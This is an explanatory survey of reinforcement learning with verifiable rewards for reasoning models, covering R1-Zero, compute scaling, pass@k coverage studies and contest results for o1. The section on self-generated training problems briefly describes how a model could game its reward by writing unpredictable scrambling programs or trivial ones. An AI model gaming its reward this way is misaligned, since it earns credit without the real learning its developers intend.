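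The test questions may also have leaked into the training text, because the base model's data ran to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its solution, which meant about six million documents in mathematics alone, but it acknowledges that this would miss paraphrases. The 2025 AIME avoids the problem because it took place after the training. R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on it, or 75%, while V3 averaged 3.3, or 22%. This 53-point gap is wider than the 41-point gap on the older questions, so leaked answers cannot explain most of the difference between the models.

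Longer answers are harder to account for, because the trained model spends thousands of tokens on a question and some of its advantage is simply extra test-time compute. DeepSeek tested this on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% of them, using 8,793 thinking tokens on average. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Letting GPT-4o answer 16 times and taking the most common answer used about 11,400 tokens in total, more than R1 used, and barely helped. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts cannot build on one another, whereas a long chain of thought can return to a mistake and fix it. The result shows that more tokens alone are not enough, but GPT-4o is another company's model, so the comparison does not show how R1-Zero's own base model would do with the same number of tokens. Researchers have debated that question extensively,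 usually by giving base models many attempts and measuring pass@k.

Even with these reservations, R1-Zero passes the first test in competition mathematics. Its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same exam is too large to be noise, and the wide gap between R1 and V3 on the 2025 exam makes leaked questions an unlikely cause. The science result is also good, though DeepSeek reports no base-model score there. R1-Zero was only 1.2 points ahead of V3 in software engineering and behind it in instruction-following. The gains extended somewhat beyond the training problems but not to every skill, which is roughly what one would expect from training that rewarded little beyond correct answers to checkable questions.

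### What more compute buys

DeepSeek's run used little compute compared with pretraining, so developers could try for larger gains by using more. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Companies publish little about what these increases achieved, so Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study whether the gains follow a predictable curve.

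They worked mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, which they had first trained to copy worked reasoning. They then applied RLVR with about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding 1,000 back. Every 100 steps they measured the pass rate, which is the share of attempts at the held-back problems that were correct. They found that the pass rate R after an amount of compute C fits the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

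Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the level at which the curve flattens out. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. In one comparison the preferred recipe had a B of about 2. With that value, a model reaches 80% of its eventual gain at twice C_mid, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The measured pass rates stayed close to the extended curve, which has a limit of 64.5%. The kind of curve researchers normally use for pretraining, fitted to the same early data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

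Several details suggest that this apparent new ceiling has little to do with the level of the people who wrote the training data. Storing the numbers in the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated limit from 52% to 61% in an early recipe. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the limit, which matches what happened to R1-Zero after step 8,200. Larger batches of questions also helped. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute and was heading for a higher limit.

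The last result supports DeepSeek's view that the base model matters a great deal. It also complicates the argument that this training overcomes the imitation ceiling, since a larger base model has learned more from human text. A developer who wants a higher limit may have to go back to pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues also tested whether more attempts per question would help, keeping the total number of attempts fixed by using fewer questions. The curves hardly changed between 8 and 32 attempts per question, even though a group of 32 is more likely to contain a rare success.

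### Ord's case that the scaling is inefficient

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that increasing reinforcement learning compute is an expensive way to improve a model. His evidence came mainly from charts OpenAI had published. In the charts for o1, roughly a hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

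Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times the compute, because the training line is about half as steep as the line for test-time compute and so needs twice as many tenfold increases. A chart for o3 fits this, rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. He estimates that ten times more reinforcement learning gives the same gain as three times more test-time compute.

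These increases were still cheap at first because reinforcement learning started so small. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only about 9% to the total cost. Once the two cost the same, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase at other companies and then a slowdown.

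Ord also tried to compare the method with pretraining. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before, which earlier estimates equate to about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Doubling the number of tenfold increases again, from three to six, means that one generation's worth of progress would take a million times more reinforcement learning, far more than any company could pay for. Ord thinks reinforcement learning has mainly helped by letting models make good use of much longer chains of thought, which cost money every time the model answers.

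The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument because it multiplies several rough exchange rates. The slope has better support, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts and that Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Epoch AI adds that a better algorithm can change the slope. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe's slope was more than twice that of ordinary GRPO, though they used far less compute than OpenAI. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

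Another reply is that responses grow longer during training. If their length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, as it roughly did for R1-Zero, the total number of tokens rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If the model's score depends on the number of steps, this alone would halve the slope on Ord's kind of chart. Ord accepted that it might explain part of the effect. If so, the inefficiency would be partly a choice, because developers can limit response length.

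Epoch AI agrees with Ord that many of the gains come through longer outputs, but doubts that they will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the total cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the smaller, cheaper models that account for some of this fall.

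The dispute matters more for the pace and cost of progress than for the imitation ceiling. An inefficient method can still pass human level if it starts out cheap enough, and neither side offers evidence that progress slows at that point. Ord himself says reinforcement learning has a record of taking systems past human level because it finds methods that are not in the data.

### Where the problems come from

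Ord's charts and the curve from Khatri and colleagues both measure compute, but training also uses up problems. DeepSeek had about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bugs from real software projects. The mathematics questions averaged 122 tokens, or about 3 million in total, which is less than a millionth of the text the base model was trained on.

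Khatri and colleagues increased compute by repeating a fixed set of problems, so their curve may flatten partly because the model had little left to learn from them. Two results support this explanation. Dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the limit. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while scores on held-back problems from the same collection kept rising, which suggests that the model was adapting to that collection more than it was getting better at mathematics.

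If so, spending more on new problems may be a cheap way to improve the returns on compute. When reinforcement learning took up a tiny part of the budget, adding compute was easier than writing new problems. Once a single run costs as much as pretraining, it makes sense to spend far more on problems as well.

Some problems have no available verifier. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that do not publish their test cases. It had an older model write small programs that generate test inputs, including very large ones designed to make slow solutions run out of time. It then checked the tests against solutions people had already submitted to the sites, discarding any test that a correct solution failed and keeping those that caught incorrect solutions. This method makes a known problem checkable with little effort, but it requires both correct and incorrect human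 solutions.

Another approach is to reuse existing material. DeepSeek turned programming problems into reasoning puzzles about the code's inputs and outputs. For example, a developer can show the model a program and an input and ask what the program will print. Running the program gives the answer, so no person has to work it out, and one program can produce many such questions.

A small extension is to have the model write its own problems. It writes a program and an input, the computer runs the program to get the answer, and the model tries to predict that answer without running the program. This removes the need for a human answer key, though what the model learned about which programs are interesting still comes from human code.

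When a model writes its own training problems, it is hard to decide which ones to reward. If the model earns a reward for problems it fails to solve, it can write a program that scrambles a number a thousand times. The answer is easy to check and nearly impossible to predict, and practising on it teaches the model nothing useful elsewhere. If the model earns a reward for problems it solves, it will write trivial programs. Rewarding problems it solves only some of the time avoids both extremes and gives GRPO groups that contain both right and wrong answers. However, arithmetic drills that the model solves half the time would score as well as a question that needs a new idea, and programs have no way to check whether a problem is worth solving that compares with how they check answers.

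Software engineering gives some idea of how much the supply of training tasks matters. DeepSeek's training produced its smallest gains there, which the company blamed on slow evaluation and a shortage of training data, not a limit of the method. Epoch AI thinks that better and more varied training tasks probably account for a large part of the progress in reinforcement learning since o1 and o3, and that developers have put much of their effort into domains beyond mathematics and coding. This is an informed guess, because companies do not publish their training tasks. If it is right, the early scaling charts understate what the method can do, because they come from models trained on a narrower range of problems.

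## Whether the training adds new ability or makes old ability reliable

R1-Zero's higher AIME score does not show whether the model can solve problems that its base model never could, or just usually solves problems that the base model solved only occasionally. If it is just more reliable, training against a verifier may not escape the imitation ceiling, because a model that learned from human text could already do, at least occasionally, everything the trained model does.

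### Base models catch up when they get more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts, roughly measures how many it can solve at all. If training adds ability, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts the base model gets.

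The mathematics tests covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Another group had already trained these models with GRPO on school and competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues ran the base and trained versions on six benchmarks, from primary-school word problems to the AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per question.

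The trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Two other models, which their developers had trained to do well on the AIME, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with diagrams.

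They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it throughout training. The table shows its percentage scores on 821 similar problems it had not trained on, and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems.

| Training steps | Olympiad-level, pass@1 | Olympiad-level, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
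| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. On the olympiad-level problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On MATH500, the trained model was ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts until step 300. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms, and all five slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on MATH500. Their statement that base models consistently win when given many attempts is therefore too strong for this experiment. There is stronger evidence that coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once, declines as training continues.

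### How one score can rise while the other falls

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 5% of the time. Training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to 0. The average scores are then as follows:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 45.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 50.0% |

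With one attempt, the trained model is nine times as likely to solve a problem, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. After 100 attempts, the base model has almost certainly solved both problems, with a 99.4% chance for each (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), while the trained model will never solve the second. Most users get one answer, so they would prefer the trained model. A researcher with a verifier and plenty of compute might prefer the base model.

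The example depends on the trained model's success rate on the second problem falling to exactly 0. If it fell to 1%, the model would score about 82% at 100 attempts and catch up with the base model by 1,000. An experiment with a few hundred attempts can hardly distinguish a problem the model can no longer solve from one it now solves rarely.

Yue and colleagues compared which problems the base and trained models solved. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23. On 51 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the base model also solved. For two AIME problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained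 models' reasoning was already present in the base models and limited by them.

Yue and colleagues attribute this to the starting point, since an attempt that strays far from what the model learned in pretraining will usually be nonsense and score zero. Less varied answers explain only part of the trained model's loss of coverage. When the researchers made its sampling as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

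By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned by copying solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found a possible reason in the attention heads of small models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens a model draws on as it writes. Copying worked solutions brought many new heads into use, and most of them stayed in use. During GRPO, heads came into use and dropped out again as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new ones remained at the end. Park and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO mostly makes better use of what a model already has. But when they switched off the new heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score rose from 40% to 53%, so it is unclear what those heads contribute.

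### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts a faulty argument as a solution if it happens to end in the right number. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would get a given question right at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. With 1,024 attempts, the probability rises to about 64%.

The way researchers estimate pass@k makes a single lucky answer count for a lot. They sample n answers to a question, count the c correct ones and compute

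pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If only one answer is right, this comes to k/n. One correct answer in 1,024 therefore counts as a full solution at k = 1,024, and on a 30-question exam it adds 3.3 points.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky answers in two ways. They removed 12 of the 30 AIME questions because the base model could sometimes answer them without writing any reasoning, and the curves on the other 18 looked similar. They also read the successful solutions to the hardest questions. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions from a set of school word problems, and to 5 of 6 from the AIME. Lucky answers therefore don't fully explain the base model's successes, but six questions are too few to show how much they matter on a hard exam.

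Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reran the comparison, counting an answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct. One of their examples is an AIME question about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square, which the question does not say, and put the intersection of the diagonals in the wrong place, but still arrived at the right answer, 480.

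Checking thousands of long solutions by hand was impractical, so Wen and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge each solution three times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under the stricter rule, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

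The judge may favour the trained model because it was instructed to mark omitted steps as errors, and a base model may omit steps in an otherwise sound solution. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts by hand on difficult problems, but they tested only one pair of models in this comparison. Programming is a useful check because a program that passes a full set of tests almost certainly didn't pass by luck. Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up on programming problems too. Lucky answers therefore explain a good part of the crossing on the AIME but probably not the crossing in general.

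Wen and colleagues also give a reason to expect GRPO to improve reasoning even though its verifier checks only the answer. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and so is rewarded, more often than faulty reasoning. Suppose a tenth of a model's attempts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.18, and with large groups the average advantage is about +1.87 for correct reasoning and −0.21 for faulty reasoning, so training favours correct reasoning on average. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this no longer holds if a faulty shortcut reaches the right answer as often as correct reasoning does. When they repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of its reasoning was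 still flawed.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

An average score can hide changes in which problems a model solves, so *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared, question by question, models before and after training. It recorded whether both versions solved each question, only the trained version did (a gain) or only the earlier version did (a loss). The tests covered mathematics, code, logic puzzles and factual questions, and usually allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts.

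| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Each model kept at least 93% of the problems its starting model could solve, but lost more problems than it gained. Some turnover would occur even if training had changed nothing, because a model that solves a problem once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and miss it in the next. But chance would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. Phi-4 gained 16 problems and lost 23, which could easily be chance, but a split of 48 gained to 175 lost is too uneven to be.

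Many of the large gains in reliability were on problems that the starting model could also solve, given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its starting model 12%, but with 2,048 attempts per question both solved every one. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, 40% to 30%. ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts on three other kinds of puzzle, so training can also add new ability, but it does so less often.

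Wu and colleagues note that their tests may accept a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and that this matters more as the number of attempts grows. On the 2024 AIME, with 8,192 attempts per question, ProRL v1 solved 83.3% of the questions and its starting model solved 93.3%. A random guesser with that many attempts would solve nearly all of them. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence about reasoning, and the puzzles and programming tasks are better evidence.

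One base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was also trained on the same data in two ways, once by copying worked solutions and once with DAPO. Copying kept or improved coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead at one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but at 256 attempts copying reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Further training on mathematics therefore does not always reduce coverage.

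### Whether longer training reverses the loss

One reply is that these experiments stopped too early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that coverage shrinks in an early phase of training and can expand in a later one. They derive this from how a model's preferences change in an average update. Leaving out constants, the push towards a method v is

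π(v) × (r(v) − r̄),

where π(v) is how often the model uses the method, r(v) is how often the method succeeds and r̄ is the model's overall success rate. The factor π(v) means that a method the model rarely tries gets only a small push, however good it is. Here is an example with three methods:

| | Familiar method | Better method | Bad method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 100% | 0% |
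| Early use | 45% | 1% | 54% |
| Early push | +0.144 | +0.007 | −0.151 |
| Later use | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Later push | −0.003 | +0.004 | −0.001 |

Early in training, the familiar method gets 20 times the push of the better one because the model uses it 45 times as often. The model shifts from the bad method to the familiar one. Once it uses the familiar method almost always, the model's overall success rate is slightly above 60%, so the familiar method is now below average. The better method then begins to replace it, but this takes a long time because the pushes are tiny at that point.

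This mechanism works only if the rare method succeeds more often than the familiar one. If the familiar method always works, every attempt gets the same reward and training does not favor the alternative, even if some other problem needs it. The model must also sample the better method during training, which may not happen in a finite run.

ProRL is the main attempt to train for longer. It started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and periodically replaced the reference model in the KL penalty so that training could continue without the model settling into a few habits. According to Yao and colleagues, ProRL argues that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities could develop. Wen and colleagues write that ProRL reports new reasoning patterns but also acknowledges a loss in pass@k.

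The figures from Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, give the longer-training argument only modest support. ProRL v2 gained 12 more problems than v1, but it also lost 12 more. In a separate 300-step run with DAPO, coverage of the 2025 AIME rose from 70.0% to 73.3% early on and then fell to 66.7%, the reverse of the order Yao and colleagues predict. Coverage of a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. The run may have been too short to reach the later phase, so this does not refute the theory, but none of these studies shows a model losing coverage and then recovering more than it lost.

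Changing the algorithm looks more promising than running it for longer. Yao and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that learns only from the below-average attempts. It makes those attempts less likely, and the freed probability spreads over everything else. On the 2025 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 66.7% of the questions within 256 attempts per question, while both its base model and the ordinary GRPO version solved 46.7%. The difference is six questions out of 30, and lucky answers may account for some of them.

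### What the base model has to know already

The studies so far use base models whose training text is unknown or too large to search, so nobody can say whether a model had already met a given kind of problem. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this by pretraining small models (100 million parameters) from scratch on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems about subjects such as animals in a zoo. Each problem needed between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO and tested the models on longer problems. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses at the final answer did not count.

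On problems with 2 to 10 operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues found. On longer problems, the result depended on the training set. When the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, slightly beyond what the base model had seen, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 points, with gains both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR adds ability when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard for the model but not hopeless.

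Much of the disagreement comes from benchmarks that leave little room for improvement. If a base model already solves 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, training can add at most 19 of the 500 problems but could lose any of the other 481. When the base model does well given many attempts, a benchmark can show a loss of coverage much more easily than a gain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models whose pretraining included very little text on a subject. They pretrained models on problems with up to 20 operations in one setting and added a small amount of text from a second setting, which contained only two-operation problems. They then used GRPO to train the models on both settings. If the second setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, the model could not learn to reason in it through GRPO. If it made up 1%, the trained model could solve problems there with as many as 20 operations.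 Many of its correct solutions to the longer problems had a different structure from those it had learned in the first setting.

The base model therefore has to supply the individual steps, and RLVR can teach the model to combine them into solutions it has not seen. It isn't clear how the 1% figure carries over to large models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, which would be less than a thousandth of a per cent of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text. If the absolute amount of text matters more than its share, large models will have passed the threshold for many subjects.

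A curriculum can supply missing steps later. A model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, and Cai, Fang and colleagues address this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026). They first give the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. They then train the model to copy a teacher model's solutions to ten problems that it barely solves and ten that it just fails to solve. Finally, they run GRPO on a range of problems that includes some the model can already solve and many near its limit. They do all this three times, sorting the problems again each time.

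Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the curriculum raised average pass@256 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and MATH500 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of those but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. They gained about six problems for each one they lost, which is close to the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found for ProRL.

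Ordinary RLVR had very different effects on different models, which its average does not show. It raised pass@256 by about 14 points for Qwen3-8B, where it beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks, but lowered pass@256 by about 15 points for Llama 3.1. So ordinary RLVR sometimes expands coverage considerably, and the choice of base model can matter more than whether training uses a curriculum.

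The size of the gain should also be treated with caution. For one model, the benchmark scores imply that the base version left 53 problems unsolved, but the count of unsolved problems is 86. The totals across all five models are close, however. One of the five starting models was the same reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, yet it scored 0% on the 2024 AIME in one attempt. A model that can mark such solutions should not score zero on the exam, so the test conditions probably held it back, perhaps by cutting off long answers. Part of the improvement may come from learning to work within those conditions.

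The curriculum is also not pure RLVR, because the model copies some solutions, though only about 20 per round. A few examples near the model's limit may be enough to produce the first successes that GRPO needs. But the teacher must solve problems that the student cannot. The strongest model has no such teacher, so its developer would need human experts or far more attempts.

### What small experiments show about large ones

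Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with 32 billion parameters or fewer because RLVR takes so much compute. Their own DAPO run took 32 GPUs for over two weeks, roughly 11,000 GPU-hours, and scored about 44% on the AIME, while the original developers had reported over 50%. R1-Zero used about nine times as many GPU-hours on a model about 20 times as large. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run produced about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as R1-Zero.

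Small experiments are good at isolating causes. Only a small model makes it practical to control every token of pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues did, or to compare six algorithms under the same conditions. Some of their findings do not depend on scale. For example, GRPO's objective does not reward a model, whatever its size, for keeping rare methods that the training problems do not need.

These results are much weaker evidence about how large the gains and losses are in a leading model. A larger base model can solve more problems at least occasionally, so it has more rare successes to build on. Companies can also train on a much wider range of problems, which should make a model less likely to discard a method just because a narrow set of problems never requires it. In the counts by Wu and colleagues, the 14-billion-parameter models lost 23 problems each, and the 1.5-billion-parameter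 models lost 163 and 175. That fits the idea that larger models lose less, but the models were also trained differently, and the smaller ones were tested on more questions.

Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model could eventually beat its base model with more training. When they increased the number of attempts per training problem from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly but remained below the base model's. They also suggest that models may need to act over several turns and respond to feedback to get beyond their starting point, but their experiments tested only single answers. An informative larger-scale test would give DeepSeek-V3-Base several hundred attempts at the exam that R1-Zero took and check its reasoning as well as its answers.

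### Whether a one-in-a-million success counts as ability

The strongest version of the claim by Yue and colleagues is that a base model can already produce every solution that its trained version produces. This claim is meaningful only with a limit on the number of attempts, because a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero and so can in principle write any text, including a proof of any provable theorem. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, and they base their argument on base models succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues likewise define what a model can solve relative to a chosen probability and sampling budget.

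The claim matters in practice at 1,024 attempts, because a company could run the base model that many times and keep the answers that pass a verifier. It matters very little at one success in a million. At 9,000 tokens per attempt, the length of R1-Zero's later responses, a million attempts would take 9 billion tokens. Somebody would also have to recognise the right answer. A verifier that wrongly accepted one bad answer in a thousand would pass about 1,000 bad answers for each good one. Without a verifier, the correct answer would be of no use because nobody could realistically pick it out from a million wrong ones.

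A success rate of one in a million can also come from ordinary steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right a quarter of the time solves the whole problem about that rarely, and at 90% per step it solves it 35% of the time. The trained model can then do something that its base model in practice could not, though one could say that the training only made old abilities reliable, since the base model could already do every step. Human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from steps that others have used before.

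Experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is limited by the steps a base model already knows. When the base model had too little experience of a subject, none of the reinforcement learning they tried made up for it. But this limit may be higher than the level of the people who wrote the training text. A solution that no person has written can still have a small probability in a base model if its steps are familiar and only their combination is new. Reinforcement learning can make the model produce that solution often, which imitation alone would not do.

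## Programming contests and short-answer exams

Researchers have relied heavily on programming contests to test whether training against a verifier can bring a model up to the level of the best human specialists. The organisers write new problems for each contest, so a model that takes part live cannot have seen the answers in its training text. People attempt the same problems in the same hours, so the model's score can be compared with theirs. An automatic judge runs every submitted program on hidden inputs, with limits on time and memory, so no expert's opinion affects the result.

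Four contests supply most of the evidence:

- Codeforces is a website with regular live contests. It gives each competitor a rating similar to the Elo ratings in chess, where a 400-point lead means roughly ten-to-one odds of beating the other player.
- The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school students. They work alone in two five-hour sessions on six problems worth 100 points each. The judge awards points for subtasks, such as handling only small inputs, and accepts up to 50 submissions per problem. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.
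- The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university students. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a problem counts only if the program passes every hidden test.
- The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring a dozen of the world's strongest competitive programmers to Japan.

Contest results are weak evidence of how well a model does other work. Each problem states exactly what the program must do, somebody has already solved it, and a strong competitor needs hours at most. RLVR trains on the same kind of problem. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes 22,000 problems collected for its contest models from programming websites and contests of the past two decades. Models perform less evenly on longer and messier work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated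 Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents, working without human help, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That was double the March figure, but an OpenAI system had already beaten every finalist at AtCoder three months earlier.

### o1 on exams with short answers

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the model averaged 11.1 out of 15 on that year's AIME with one attempt per question, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 12.5. Making 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a learned grader, a model that scores answers where no exact verifier is available, raised it to 13.9.

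OpenAI said that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the United States, but that rank was based on its score of 13.9. The fairer figure is 11.1, because a student hands in only one set of answers. Ranking in the top 500 is also some way from ranking first, and an exam with a maximum score of 15 cannot distinguish among the very best entrants. Olympiads that require written proofs are harder to mark but test more.

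OpenAI also hired people with PhDs to answer the science questions in GPQA, and o1 beat them with 77.3% on one attempt. It gained 33 points over GPT-4o in physics (59.5% to 92.8%) and 25 in chemistry, but only 8 in biology. Plausibly the physics questions depend more on long calculations, which this kind of training improves, and the biology questions more on knowing facts. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not more capable than a PhD in all respects. It also compared o1 with PhD holders as a group, who are easier to outscore than the best specialist in each subject.

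OpenAI simulated Codeforces contests held after o1's training data ended, using the full set of tests for each problem. o1 earned a rating of 1,673, better than 89% of competitors, while GPT-4o earned 808, better than 11%. An earlier system, AlphaCode 2, had reached the 85th percentile by writing up to a million programs per problem and picking ten to submit. o1 did slightly better without a selection procedure built for programming, so most of its score came from the model itself.

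### Choosing 50 programs out of thousands

For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming to produce o1-ioi. The model competed live with the same ten-hour limit and 50 submissions per problem as the students, but it generated thousands of programs for each subtask.

Suppose that one program in 1,000 solves a given subtask. A pool of 10,000 programs will then contain about ten correct ones. If the system submits 50 at random, it has only about a 5% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The answer is almost certainly in the pool, and the difficulty is finding it. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how o1-ioi went about it:

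1. The system treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it.
2. The model wrote small programs that generate random test inputs, and others that check whether an input obeys the rules of the problem. The system kept an input if at least 75% of the checkers accepted it.
3. It ran every candidate on 256 of these inputs and put programs with identical outputs in one cluster. Correct programs agree with each other, so ten correct programs can end up together, and submitting one of them is enough.
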